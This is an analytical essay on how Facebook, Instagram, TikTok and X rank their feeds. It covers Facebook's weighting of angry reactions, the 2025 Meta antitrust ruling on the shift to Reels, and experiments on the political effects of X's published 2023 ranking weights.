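| 2018, after the first cut | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
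| From September 2020 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

An employee had warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam and clickbait. Zuckerberg had told a user that people could click "angry" to show they disliked something, but this made Facebook show them more of it. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

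That July a proposal began to circulate that would have cut the weight of several reactions to that of a like, or to zero. Managers dropped a worldwide version at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Some employees thought anger could be useful, for example in protests against corrupt governments. The documents suggest that in this case Facebook was reluctant to decide which emotions were good for people, and they contain no mention of a fear of losing engagement. But Facebook had already made a decision about emotions when it gave "angry" a weight of four or five.

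The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that headlines about "five points for anger" were misleading, since "love" had the same weight and users clicked it 25 to 30 times as often. Click counts from 2020 support this: each week people clicked "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. With reactions at five points, "angry" would have supplied less than 2 percent of the points from all three. But "angry" clicks were concentrated on particular kinds of post, so the weight could matter a great deal for those posts while making little difference to the average feed.

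After Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. The company could probably have made this change a year earlier without hurting its engagement target.

Facebook also had trouble demoting posts that its software had judged harmful. It could halve a post's score, which was usually enough because the average was a few hundred. In 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Facebook would have had to halve such a score more than twenty times to reach the average. One employee called it a "scary thought" that demotions of civic posts were not working. Live video, which Facebook wanted people to adopt, had a weight of up to 600. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook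 capped the weight at 60.

### Less politics, then more

Facebook's next repair covered all political content. In February 2021, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced in *Political Content in Feeds* that the company would temporarily show less of it to a small share of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and then in the US. Users had complained that politics was taking over their feeds. By August, Facebook was testing a ranking that gave less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share a political post, and more to how likely they were to give negative feedback. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of News Feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. The year before, Zuckerberg had declined to launch a similar repair broadly.

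In late 2021 Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's board, tired of accusations of bias and censorship, chose the most drastic option their staff had offered. They told the company to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible, The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023. Views of news from outlets that Facebook rated highly, such as CNN and Fox News, fell by more than views of less trusted ones. Complaints about misinformation rose, donations through Facebook's charity tool fell, and users disliked the result. Zuckerberg ended the experiment by the end of June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*.

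A month later Facebook adopted the milder version worldwide, giving less weight to comments and shares on political posts. Social Media Today quoted Meta's estimate that politics had fallen from about 6 percent of what people viewed around the 2020 election to less than 3 percent. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 5.2 million posts by 40 news organizations, along with the reactions to them, and reaches a similar conclusion about news.

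Producers of political content hardly reacted to the 2021 change. In the data that Zaman and colleagues collected, the number of political posts fell by only about half a percent, and their share of all posts did not move significantly. Political pages exist to talk about politics and will presumably keep doing so for a smaller audience, whereas a recipe page has less reason to continue without readers. If that is right, Facebook could halve the amount of politics people saw within two years, but the supply of political posts that built up under the 2018 ranking was still there when it changed its mind.

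Meta began to reverse its reduction of political content in January 2025. Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025) reported that the company would recommend more political posts to people who seemed to want them. By September, Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* said it would begin to treat politics more like any other subject. Meta cited users' preferences to justify both the reduction and the reversal. Some users do want more politics and others want less, but the reversal was also part of a wider overhaul of Meta's moderation policies, so demand probably doesn't fully explain it.

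### Facebook's reply and the 2020 experiment

When Hagey and Horwitz published their findings in 2021, a Facebook spokesman answered: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He pointed out that American partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff that autumn, Facebook added that polarization had fallen in several countries where many people use social media. The company also conceded that the 2018 change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

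Facebook is probably right about the divisions, but its researchers had made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded hostile posts and that publishers and parties were responding by making more of them. That claim could be true even if no reader's opinion changed.

The best test of how the feed affects readers' opinions is an experiment by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave a random group of consenting American users a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the normal ranked feed. The effects on what people did and saw were large. Users with the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time on the platform than the average US user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more than the average, or about a fifth less time than the ranked group.

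| Share of the Facebook feed | Ranked | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The ranked feed contained less material from untrustworthy sources. But it also contained much more incivility, which one would expect from a system that rewards long comments. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how polarized they were or how much they knew about politics.

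Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Facebook's standard ranking was highly unusual in those months. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break glass" changes, and it has never disclosed many of their details and dates. Using separate data on news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent during that period. The chronological feed may therefore have looked worse by comparison than in an ordinary year.

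Their criticism weakens the result about untrustworthy sources but probably does not reverse it. Without a 24 percent reduction, the share of content from these sources in the ranked feed would have been about 3.4 percent instead of 2.6 percent, still below the chronological feed's 4.4 percent. The estimate is rough because the two studies define "untrustworthy" differently and the emergency measures were not in force for the whole experiment. Facebook had also removed downstream MSI from civic posts that spring and set the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September. The experiment therefore tested a partly repaired system, with emergency measures in force for part of the time, and does not show how the ranking of 2018 and 2019 compared with a chronological feed.

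The finding on polarization has other limits. The blog tecunningham (2023) calculates that this experiment and two related ones could rule out effects larger than about 0.03 standard deviations, while Americans' hostility toward the other party has grown by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years. But the experiments changed each participant's feed and not their friends' feeds, and the surveys came after about six weeks on average. The blog's guess is that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger, which would still be at most about 0.6 standard deviations. It nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the growth, because the growth began long before Facebook and was fastest between 1996 and 2012 among the groups least likely to be online. According to PsyPost (2026), researchers who later ran an experiment on X suspected another problem, that switching off a ranking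 system does not undo its earlier effects on users' habits.

Like an ordinary A/B test, the experiment could not capture how producers respond to ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter's ranking, also points out this limit. The volunteers with chronological feeds were reading posts by people who had spent nearly three years learning what MSI rewarded.

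## How Facebook and Instagram moved from friends' posts to recommended video

When Facebook changed its ranking in January 2018, it promised people more posts from friends and family. Seven years later, Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram viewing friends' content. The *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) by Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia takes these figures from Meta's internal records.

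The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, sued Meta in December 2020. It argued that Meta held a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and had protected it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta replied that people now used its apps mostly to watch strangers' videos, as they used TikTok and YouTube. The case therefore depended on what people do on Facebook and Instagram, and both sides gave the court years of internal tests, emails and surveys. Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. *Key Excerpts* (Lima-Strong, 2025) called the ruling arguably the biggest setback so far for the US antitrust movement.

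Meta had a legal interest in showing that friends' posts had become a small part of its apps, and the FTC in showing that they had not. What employees wrote to each other while running the apps is usually better evidence than executives' trial testimony.

### What people see on the two apps

Meta's staff call content "connected" if it comes from accounts that a user has friended or followed, and "unconnected" otherwise. The court found that by January 2025 friends' original posts made up less than 15 percent of the posts in Facebook's feed and 5 percent of those in Instagram's. Another Meta document puts Facebook's share at 25 percent, possibly because it includes posts that friends reshared. Reels, which are short videos that come entirely from unconnected accounts, took up most of Americans' time on Instagram and were the most-used part of Facebook.

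The shift away from friends' posts continued in the two years to January 2025. The share of time Americans spent viewing them fell by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram, so at the start of 2023 it must have been roughly 22 percent on Facebook and 11 percent on Instagram.

Friends' posts can take up a smaller share of people's time even if people look at them as much as before. Suppose someone spends 100 minutes a week on Instagram, ten of them on friends' posts, and Reels then adds 48 minutes. The friends' share drops from 10 percent to under 7 percent. In one of Meta's tests, however, people who had Reels spent less time on their Instagram feed and slightly less on Stories, the posts that disappear after a day. Part of the fall in share therefore probably came from people spending less time on friends' posts.

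People had moved their conversations with friends from the feed to private messages. In 2018, Facebook users were already sending 63 private messages for every post. By 2025, only about one in 20 of Facebook's daily users shared an original post in the feed on a given day, and on Instagram it was one in 30 or 40.

### How TikTok chooses videos

TikTok reached the United States in 2018. Its users spend more than 70 percent of their time on the For You page, where the ranking system picks videos based on each user's apparent interests. Facebook and Instagram had built their feeds around the people each user knew. Because TikTok relies on interests instead, a newcomer with no friends on the app can still get a full feed.

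In 2021 The New York Times reported on an internal TikTok document that explained the ranking to employees. It gave a simplified version of the score for each video:

score = (P_like × V_like) + (P_comment × V_comment) + (E_playtime × V_playtime) + (P_play × V_play)

Each P is a predicted probability, E_playtime is the expected viewing time, and each V is a weight. According to the document, TikTok tried to gain more daily users by optimizing for time spent and for whether people came back.

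TikTok's formula is the same kind of weighted sum that Facebook used in 2018, but it has no term for how well the user knows the person who posted. Suppose a cousin's video scores 0.4 and a stranger's video scores 1.0. Under Facebook's 2018 rules, the system could multiply the stranger's score by 0.3, which would put the cousin's video first, while TikTok's formula would put the stranger's video first.

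TikTok also had far more videos to choose from. If one post in 1,000 would delight a particular user, and that user's friends have written 200 posts, the chance that at least one of them will delight the user is about 18 percent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). A million strangers' videos would include about 1,000 that did. Even if friends' posts were ten times as likely to delight the user, only about two of the 200 would. Finding the 1,000 videos is difficult, and takes a good prediction model and a lot of computing.

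### Reels and the main feeds

Meta's executives had begun to reconsider video before TikTok became popular. They had been debating whether more video would take time away from the rest of Facebook. In October 2018, nine months after Zuckerberg had presented passive video as bad for people, YouTube went down for 90 minutes and time spent on Facebook rose by 7 percent. One executive wrote that night that YouTube "cannibalizes us already". The outage helped persuade Meta to invest billions in video.

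TikTok then took users' time directly from Facebook and Instagram. In 2019 Meta's analysts attributed almost a quarter of Instagram's year-on-year decline in time spent to TikTok. By 2021 they estimated that TikTok was reducing active users' time on Facebook by 4 to 7 percent, and by 17 to 26 percent among those who had installed TikTok. Young adults had cut their time on Meta's apps by 11 percent in 18 months. Alex Schultz, Meta's chief marketing officer, testified that the company's leaders had dinner with Zuckerberg about once a month and that each dinner began with a report on TikTok's growth and Meta's progress with Reels. Adam Mosseri, who had moved from News Feed to run Instagram, gave the report.

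Meta added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. Mosseri told the court that his teams had put Reels into the feed, the search page, the tool for making posts and users' profiles, and had also given them their own tab. For Reels, Meta had to train a large recommendation model, rebuild its video player and give creators tools to make the videos. The court put the cost at about $4 billion in 2024 and $4.5 billion in 2025.

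Reels also carried fewer adverts than the posts they displaced. TikTok's staff estimated that the shift would cost Meta 6 percent of its advertising revenue in 2022. Schultz told colleagues that "we have to provide consumers the formats they want first and monetize second". Meta had added more adverts to its mobile app and Stories once people were using them, and by the time of the trial it had started to do the same with Reels. It was therefore giving up revenue in the hope of a later return, much as YouTube's leaders did in 2012 when they gave up views for watch time.

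Many users objected in 2022, when Instagram was testing a full-screen feed that resembled TikTok's and showing more recommended posts. In July, Kim Kardashian and Kylie Jenner shared a request for the company to "make Instagram Instagram again" and show people their friends' photos. Mosseri at first defended the move to video. Zuckerberg then told investors that recommendations made up about 15 percent of the Facebook feed, and that he expected the share to more than double by the end of 2023. Two days after defending the move, Mosseri told Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, that Instagram would end the full-screen test and show fewer recommendations until it had improved them.

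Instagram's retreat was brief. Between February 2023 and January 2025, the share of Americans' Instagram time that went to Reels more than tripled.

Shortly before the trial opened in April 2025, Facebook launched a Friends tab that shows only friends' content. It had no adverts because Meta first wanted to make sure people would use it, according to Tom Alison, the head of Facebook. TikTok's Friends tab accounts for about 1 percent of time on the app. Facebook's tab is a small concession, because people have to look for it and the mixed feed is still the default on both of Meta's apps. Clifford Lampe, an expert witness for the FTC, described the effect of an app's default settings on behaviour as "incredibly powerful".

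### The six causes that the judge gives

Boasberg attributes the change to six developments, two of which were outside Meta's control. The share of Americans with a smartphone rose from 35 percent in 2011 to 91 percent in 2024, which made it easy to keep up with friends in group chats. Mobile data also became fast and cheap enough for people to watch video anywhere.

TikTok's arrival was also outside Meta's control, although Meta's leaders chose how to respond. Better AI was another cause of the shift to recommended video, because it let TikTok and Meta search billions of posts for the few that would hold a given user's attention. Meta built its own recommendation models, so the use of better AI on its apps was as much Meta's decision as an outside circumstance.

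The other two causes concern the users. After ten years or more on Facebook, many users had friend lists full of old classmates and people they had met once. An executive wrote in April 2022 that "a lot of people's friend graphs are stale". People had also become less willing to post to hundreds of acquaintances at once, so Meta had fewer friends' posts to show. In a presentation, Instagram employees attributed friends' shrinking share of the feed to "inventory decline", meaning they were running out of friends' posts, and concluded that the ranking was unlikely to be the reason.

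Personal posting on Facebook was already falling in 2015, three years before TikTok reached the US and six years before Reels reached Facebook, so Reels can't have started the decline.

Meta may still have worsened the shortage of friends' posts, as the Facebook employee suggested in 2018 when blaming the ranking for discouraging personal posts. The *Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025), which sets out the agency's version of the evidence, adds that Meta's staff found a link between seeing friends' posts and writing them. Someone who sees fewer friends' posts writes fewer, which leaves that person's friends with less to see. If this loop is strong, earlier ranking decisions caused part of the shortage, even if today's ranking shows every good post it can find.

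The FTC also says that Meta deliberately shifted Instagram away from friends in 2018, the same year Facebook promised to favour them. According to the FTC, which cites Zuckerberg's testimony and company emails, he was worried that Instagram was drawing people away from Facebook. Meta changed Instagram's account suggestions to recommend more public figures in place of people users knew.

### Tests of what users prefer

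Boasberg relied on two experiments to decide what users want. In the first, Facebook showed some people 20 percent more content from friends and others 20 percent less. Time on Facebook was "virtually unchanged" in both groups, though the opinion doesn't give an exact figure.

In the second, Meta gave Reels to most Instagram users and withheld them from a control group. The users with Reels spent 48 percent more time on Instagram, opened it over 10 percent more often and were about 5 percent less likely to stop using it. "It's insane," Mosseri testified, adding that he could think of nothing else that had changed time spent nearly as much. A similar test on Facebook had similar results. Boasberg concluded that Meta was "giving its customers what they want".

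The two tests differ too much in size to be compared directly. If friends' posts make up 15 of every 100 in a feed, a 20 percent increase adds three. The ranking system has already shown the friends' posts it rates highest, so the three extra ones come from lower down the list. The Reels test removed a whole product, including its best videos. A comparable test would have removed all friends' posts from some people's feeds, and the opinion describes no such test. The experiments show that Reels add a lot to the time people spend on Instagram and that a few more middling posts from friends do very little to increase time on Facebook, but they don't show how much people value their friends' best posts.

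The FTC cites tests with a different result, quoting an Instagram presentation in which employees wrote that experiments with more friends' content "increase IG time spent", along with interaction and posting. Boasberg quotes the same presentation on the shortage of friends' posts but doesn't discuss these experiments. The FTC doesn't give the experiments' size or dates, so it is hard to say how much they should count against the Facebook result.

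Boasberg and the FTC cite the same page of a Facebook presentation. Boasberg reads it as showing that changing the amount of friends' content did not change time spent. The FTC reads it as showing that more of what friends reshare raised MSI, and that friends' original posts were the main way to get people to post. Both can be right, because people may comment more without staying longer. A team targeting MSI would have launched the version with more friends' posts, while a team targeting time spent would have seen no reason to.

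### Where people go when an app is missing

Boasberg also asked which apps people treat as substitutes. He thought the best evidence was an experiment by John List, an economist Meta had hired as an expert witness. List recruited 6,000 people, tracked their phone use for four weeks, and then paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those who were paid cut their time on the app by about two-thirds.

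List then compared each app's share of the freed time with its share of the person's time beforehand. If someone already spent 10 percent of their time on YouTube and gave it 10 percent of the freed time, the ratio of the two shares would be 1, and YouTube would not be a special replacement for Instagram.

| App that gained time | Ratio when people cut Facebook | Ratio when people cut Instagram |
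|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Bans and outages gave similar results. Nine months after India banned TikTok in 2020, Indians were spending over 60 percent more time on Facebook. Facebook use had not changed in List's comparison group, a weighted average of other countries whose earlier usage had matched India's. Time on Instagram rose by 150 percent in India and by about 25 percent in the comparison group, so the ban appears to have doubled it. Some of the growth may be due to Reels, which Instagram introduced that year, if India got the feature before the other countries did. When TikTok was unavailable in the US for half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58 to 72 percent more than on earlier weekends.

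Meta's apps failed for several hours in October 2021, when Reels were new. During the outage, time spent on TikTok rose more than time on any other app, and time on Snapchat rose less than a third as much. Boasberg inferred that people were replacing friends' posts with strangers' videos. They were, but this doesn't show that they preferred the videos, since they had little choice while their friends' posts were on the apps that had failed.

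These results are good evidence that TikTok competes with Meta for people's time, which was the legal question. They are weaker evidence of which kind of content people would choose if they had plenty of both.

Part of the evidence on this point is still secret. The first public version of the opinion hid even Meta's exact market share, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*. On 2 December 2025, Boasberg issued a revised version with "minimal redactions", according to Mealey's *Revised Opinion Issued Finding No Monopoly In FTC Rival Buying Suit* (2025). Boasberg cites Snapchat's research on its users as further confirmation that people use TikTok in place of friends' content, but the revised version still redacts that research, so readers can't check what Snapchat found.

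### What users say and what they watch

Meta's surveys had shown for years that people wanted to see more from their friends. According to the FTC, employees wrote that not seeing posts from enough friends was a top complaint, second only to seeing too many adverts. Others wrote that a consistent theme of their research was that "users want their Feed to contain more friend content".

The FTC argued that Meta had neglected users' demand for friends' posts because it had no serious competitor in providing them. Employees had written that friend sharing was a big asset but "we're not investing as much in it", and that Meta had moved staff from Stories to Reels. They also wrote that Instagram underinvested in mutual follows, although it considered these the most valuable kind. The FTC chose these statements to support its case, but employees wrote them for their own purposes, and several teams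 made the same complaint.

Boasberg said the theory "makes no sense", because Meta had no reason to push people away from its most profitable posts toward Reels, which earned less. His argument about monopoly is persuasive, but it doesn't refute the claim that Meta underinvested in friends' posts. Competition explains the neglect better than monopoly does, because a company that is losing its young users to TikTok has a strong reason to move engineers from Stories to Reels.

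Boasberg also gave more weight to what people did than to what they told surveys, and the evidence about TikTok offers some support for this. In one survey, 51 percent of respondents said they used TikTok to watch videos posted by their friends, yet TikTok's users spend only about 1 percent of their time in its Friends tab. They may also see some friends' videos on the For You page, but the gap is so wide that the survey answers probably overstate how much friends matter on TikTok.

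However, time spent is not very sensitive to things that annoy people. Adverts were the top complaint, yet a small test group that Facebook shows no adverts spends only 7 percent more time on it. A 20 percent change in friends' content, the subject of the second most common complaint, could therefore matter to people without noticeably changing the time they spend. Boasberg interprets the 7 percent as a sign that users hardly mind adverts, and he has other evidence, since fewer than 0.01 percent of users in Europe have paid for Meta's advert-free versions. But people also refuse to pay for many things they would like to have.

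People's viewing shows only what they prefer among the available posts. Someone who skips a former classmate's update to watch a stranger cook prefers the video to that update, but may still wish for a feed in which close friends post often, as they did in 2012. No one can choose that feed alone, because it depends on what everyone else posts. A survey answer favoring friends' posts and the same person's viewing time can therefore both be accurate, but a ranking system that learns from viewing time will not take the survey answer into account.

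Boasberg took it as common sense that Meta tries to maximize the time people spend on its apps and that it shows them what they "most want to see", as though these were the same aim. Goodrow had made a similar argument for watch time at YouTube, which later added satisfaction ratings.

### Whether Meta's leaders chose this direction

Meta's stated purpose changed much less than its feeds did. In 2012 Facebook told investors that its top priority was building products that connect people with their friends. It said in 2016 that its feed would put friends first, and promised the same in 2018. In April 2025 it still invited people on its login page to "connect with friends, family, and people you know". If leaders had simply restated their aims to fit how people used the apps, one might expect them to have changed these public statements first.

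Executives were franker inside the company, writing in April 2022 about stale friend lists and the shift to Reels. When employees asked Alison "Are we chasing TikTok?", he suggested that TikTok was chasing Facebook, since it kept adding social features. In August 2022 he wrote that Meta was not the only company blending recommendations with posts from friends. TikTok was adding social features, but they remained a tiny part of its app, while Reels took over much of Meta's. Alison's reply sounds like an attempt to reassure staff who had noticed that Meta was doing most of the copying.

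At the trial, Mosseri testified that Instagram and TikTok had "met in the middle". The court also heard that friends' content was becoming "a supporting part of the cast instead of the main character". Meta's defence depended on this shift being real, and neither remark is evidence of what its leaders intended in 2018.

Meta's leaders spent billions on Reels, gave up advertising revenue, put the videos into every part of Instagram and told investors that recommendations would double. They went ahead even after users had complained loudly. The strategy was deliberate, but they adopted it because their users were leaving. People were already moving their time to TikTok in 2019, before Meta had Reels.

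The target metric then made the shift hard to reverse. Mosseri said that at Instagram "we fight for basis points" (gains of 0.01 percent). A team that works for such gains will not hold back a feature that raises time spent by 48 percent, and anyone who wanted to show more posts from friends would have had to argue against the largest test result Mosseri had seen in 17 years at the company. In 2018 Zuckerberg had been willing to give up viewing that he thought had little value. Nothing in the court's findings suggests that he considered doing so again once users could spend that time on TikTok instead.

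### The appeal

The FTC announced on 20 January 2026 that it would appeal. Law360's *FTC Must Scale A Slick Wall To Revive Meta Suit* (2026) reported that the agency disputed both Boasberg's account of the market and his decision to judge Meta's power as it stands today. *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (Koenig, 2026) reported that the agency argued in its May brief that Boasberg should have considered whether Meta held a monopoly when the FTC sued, not when the case reached trial.

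The date matters because the apps changed quickly. Boasberg acknowledged that apps for keeping up with friends "may have been a market unto themselves" in 2020. Meta had just launched Reels, and TikTok had about 93 million monthly users in the US, compared with more than 170 million in 2025. If the appeals court accepts the FTC's argument, Meta's later move to recommended video will be less useful as a defence.

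Meta's August reply to the FTC's attempt to revive its monopoly case relied on the small share of friends' posts in its feeds (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta that month. In October, the FTC again urged the judges to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

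## X: published ranking weights and the owner's stated aims

Outsiders learned how Facebook ranked posts mainly from leaked documents and a lawsuit. Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company and a few months before he renamed it X. Musk also said publicly what he wanted the ranking to achieve, so anyone could compare his aim with the weights in the code.

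Twitter withheld its models' training data and internal parameters, along with any code it thought would compromise users' safety or help bad actors, Social Media Today reported. But it did publish the ranking weights, which worked as Facebook's did.

### The weights of 2023

Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights for likes, retweets, replies and profile clicks, and Social Media Today gives the weight for a reply that the original post's author then engages with.

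| Predicted action | Weight | Equivalent in predicted likes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Retweet | 1.0 | 2 |
| "Good" click on a profile | 12.0 | 24 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 150 |

Other accounts of the same release give different numbers. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets, which would be 54 likes. According to Landian News, Twitter later replaced the weights it first posted, which probably explains the difference. A reader quoted in the blog post *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* concluded that likes counted 30 times as much as replies, but probably used weights from an earlier, rougher stage that narrows down the candidate tweets. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a later walk-through of the code, confirms 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply.

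If a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a museum's photo and a 0.2 percent chance of replying to it, the photo scores (0.10 × 0.5) + (0.002 × 13.5) = 0.077. If the same user has a 3 percent chance of liking an insult aimed at a politician, a 1 percent chance of replying, and a 0.2 percent chance of replying and getting an answer from the author, the insult scores (0.03 × 0.5) + (0.01 × 13.5) + (0.002 × 75) = 0.30. That is almost four times the photo's score, and half of it comes from the 0.2 percent chance that the author answers.

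Replies are rare, so they need a larger weight to affect the ranking, but the 2023 reply weight of 13.5 more than makes up for their rarity. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that replies made up 6.8 percent of the likes, reposts and replies they recorded in 2024. In 100 such actions, replies would earn about 92 points at the 2023 weights. Likes would earn at most 47, and only if there were no reposts.

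### "Unregretted user-seconds"

Musk told a conference in 2023 that the goal for Twitter was to "maximize the unregretted user time", according to Gizmodo's *No Regrets*. He has also spoken of unregretted user-minutes and user-seconds. The idea is a good one because people can spend an hour on something and wish they hadn't, which YouTube's watch-time target did not account for.

Musk also had a commercial reason to care about time. Fortune (2023) reported that he told investors people spent 120 to 130 million hours a day on Twitter, and that the company earned only five or six cents an hour from it, or about $7 million a day. He hoped to reach 15 to 25 cents an hour. An advert may earn as much during an hour that someone later regrets, so he could not use revenue to judge whether he was meeting the other half of his aim, which was that people not regret their time.

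The ranking weights X published in 2023 covered ten kinds of predicted engagement, including watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Predicted reports and other negative feedback lowered the score, but those are immediate reactions to a single post, and no weight covered regret. Someone who argues with a stranger all evening produces replies, answers and long visits, which all raise the score even if that person later regrets it.

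Musk asked users, in a poll on the site, whether they regretted their time there more or less than before he took over. The poll reached only those who happened to see it, and it didn't ask which posts they regretted, whereas YouTube's surveys had asked about particular videos. Gogarty and Seavey (2023), in *Elon Musk promised to “optimize unregretted user-minutes” on Twitter*, written for the campaign group Media Matters, noted that Musk called unregretted user-minutes "the metric that matters most" although it was unclear how Twitter measured them. By the following January he had a new metric with no mention of regret in its name, "user seconds" (Robison, 2024, *Elon Musk’s new ‘user seconds’ metric is another curious chapter*).

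### What users thought of the tweets chosen for them

Smitha Milli and colleagues came closer to measuring regret than Twitter's published weights did. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, they recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, the month before Twitter released its ranking code. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers mixed these in random order with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants said what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

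The ranked tweets were more emotional than the chronological ones, and the political tweets among them were more partisan and more hostile toward the other side. Participants also felt worse about their political opponents after reading them. Labels from the language model GPT-4 for the same tweets gave broadly similar results, so the finding does not depend only on participants' judgments.

The ranked timeline made people feel more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, which were all the emotions the survey asked about. This surprised the researchers, who had expected it to make people happier and less angry because companies test their rankings for whether users come back. A ranking that rewards strong emotional responses of any kind would have this effect.

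Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking picked for them, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the ranked timeline than on the chronological one. The extra time was therefore poor evidence that people were getting the political tweets they wanted.

Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the tweets that each participant said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the participant's views. The participants were crowd workers who judged a handful of tweets in a survey, and some may have given the answers they thought they should. That could explain why they rejected hostile tweets, but it less easily explains why they said the tweets had left them angrier.

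### An experiment on political opinions

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the ranked feed changes what people think. In summer 2023, without X's help, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85 percent said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

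Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. This let the researchers test both switching the ranking off for people who were used to it and switching it on for people who had been without it. The test of switching it on covered 1,206 people.

| Users who began with the chronological feed | Stayed on it | Switched to the ranked feed |
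|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Those who switched also gave more priority to issues such as immigration, inflation and crime, which Republicans tend to stress. Across all the questions on policy and current events, their answers moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which is a small shift, though it took place over only seven weeks. They did not become more likely to call themselves Republicans or more hostile to the other party, and their sense of well-being did not change. The shift seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to be sure.

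Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. The group that had it switched off was three times as large, so a shift of the same size would have been easier to detect.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people began to follow. Users who got the ranked feed saw more posts from political activists and followed some of the conservative ones. Those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too, where posts from conservative accounts were 60 percent more common than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years already follows such accounts and keeps seeing them after turning the ranking off. This may be why the 2020 Facebook experiment, which only switched ranking off, found no effect on opinions.

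The explanation is plausible, but people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who keep the default. Those who chose it were older and better educated on average, and they used X more for news. The researchers adjusted for such differences and the results held, but they could not adjust for personality. People who like to control their own feed might react differently to losing that control.

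Users' choices also mattered. The ranked feed increased the share of posts from liberal activists by 3.1 percentage points and from conservative activists by 2.8 points, but only the conservative activists gained followers as a result.

### Where the political tilt came from

The ranked feed in that experiment tilted to the right compared with the accounts people had chosen to follow, but it still contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones.

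| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |

The largest change was the loss of news. In the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), Roland Hodler called it "shocking" to see activists' simplistic statements promoted over good journalism. The published weights probably contribute to this because they raise the ranking of posts that get replies and whose authors respond to them. News headlines give most people little reason to reply, and newspapers' accounts rarely answer those who do.

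Some critics attributed the tilt to Musk. The 2023 code contained the labels "author_is_elon", "author_is_republican" and "author_is_democrat". Gregor Wiedemann, a social scientist quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, took that code as direct evidence of a preference for Musk's posts and for Republicans. The labels alone do not prove this, because engineers could also use them to measure how a change affects each group. Even that use could help Musk, because a team that sees in its test results that a change lowers his reach has a good reason not to launch it.

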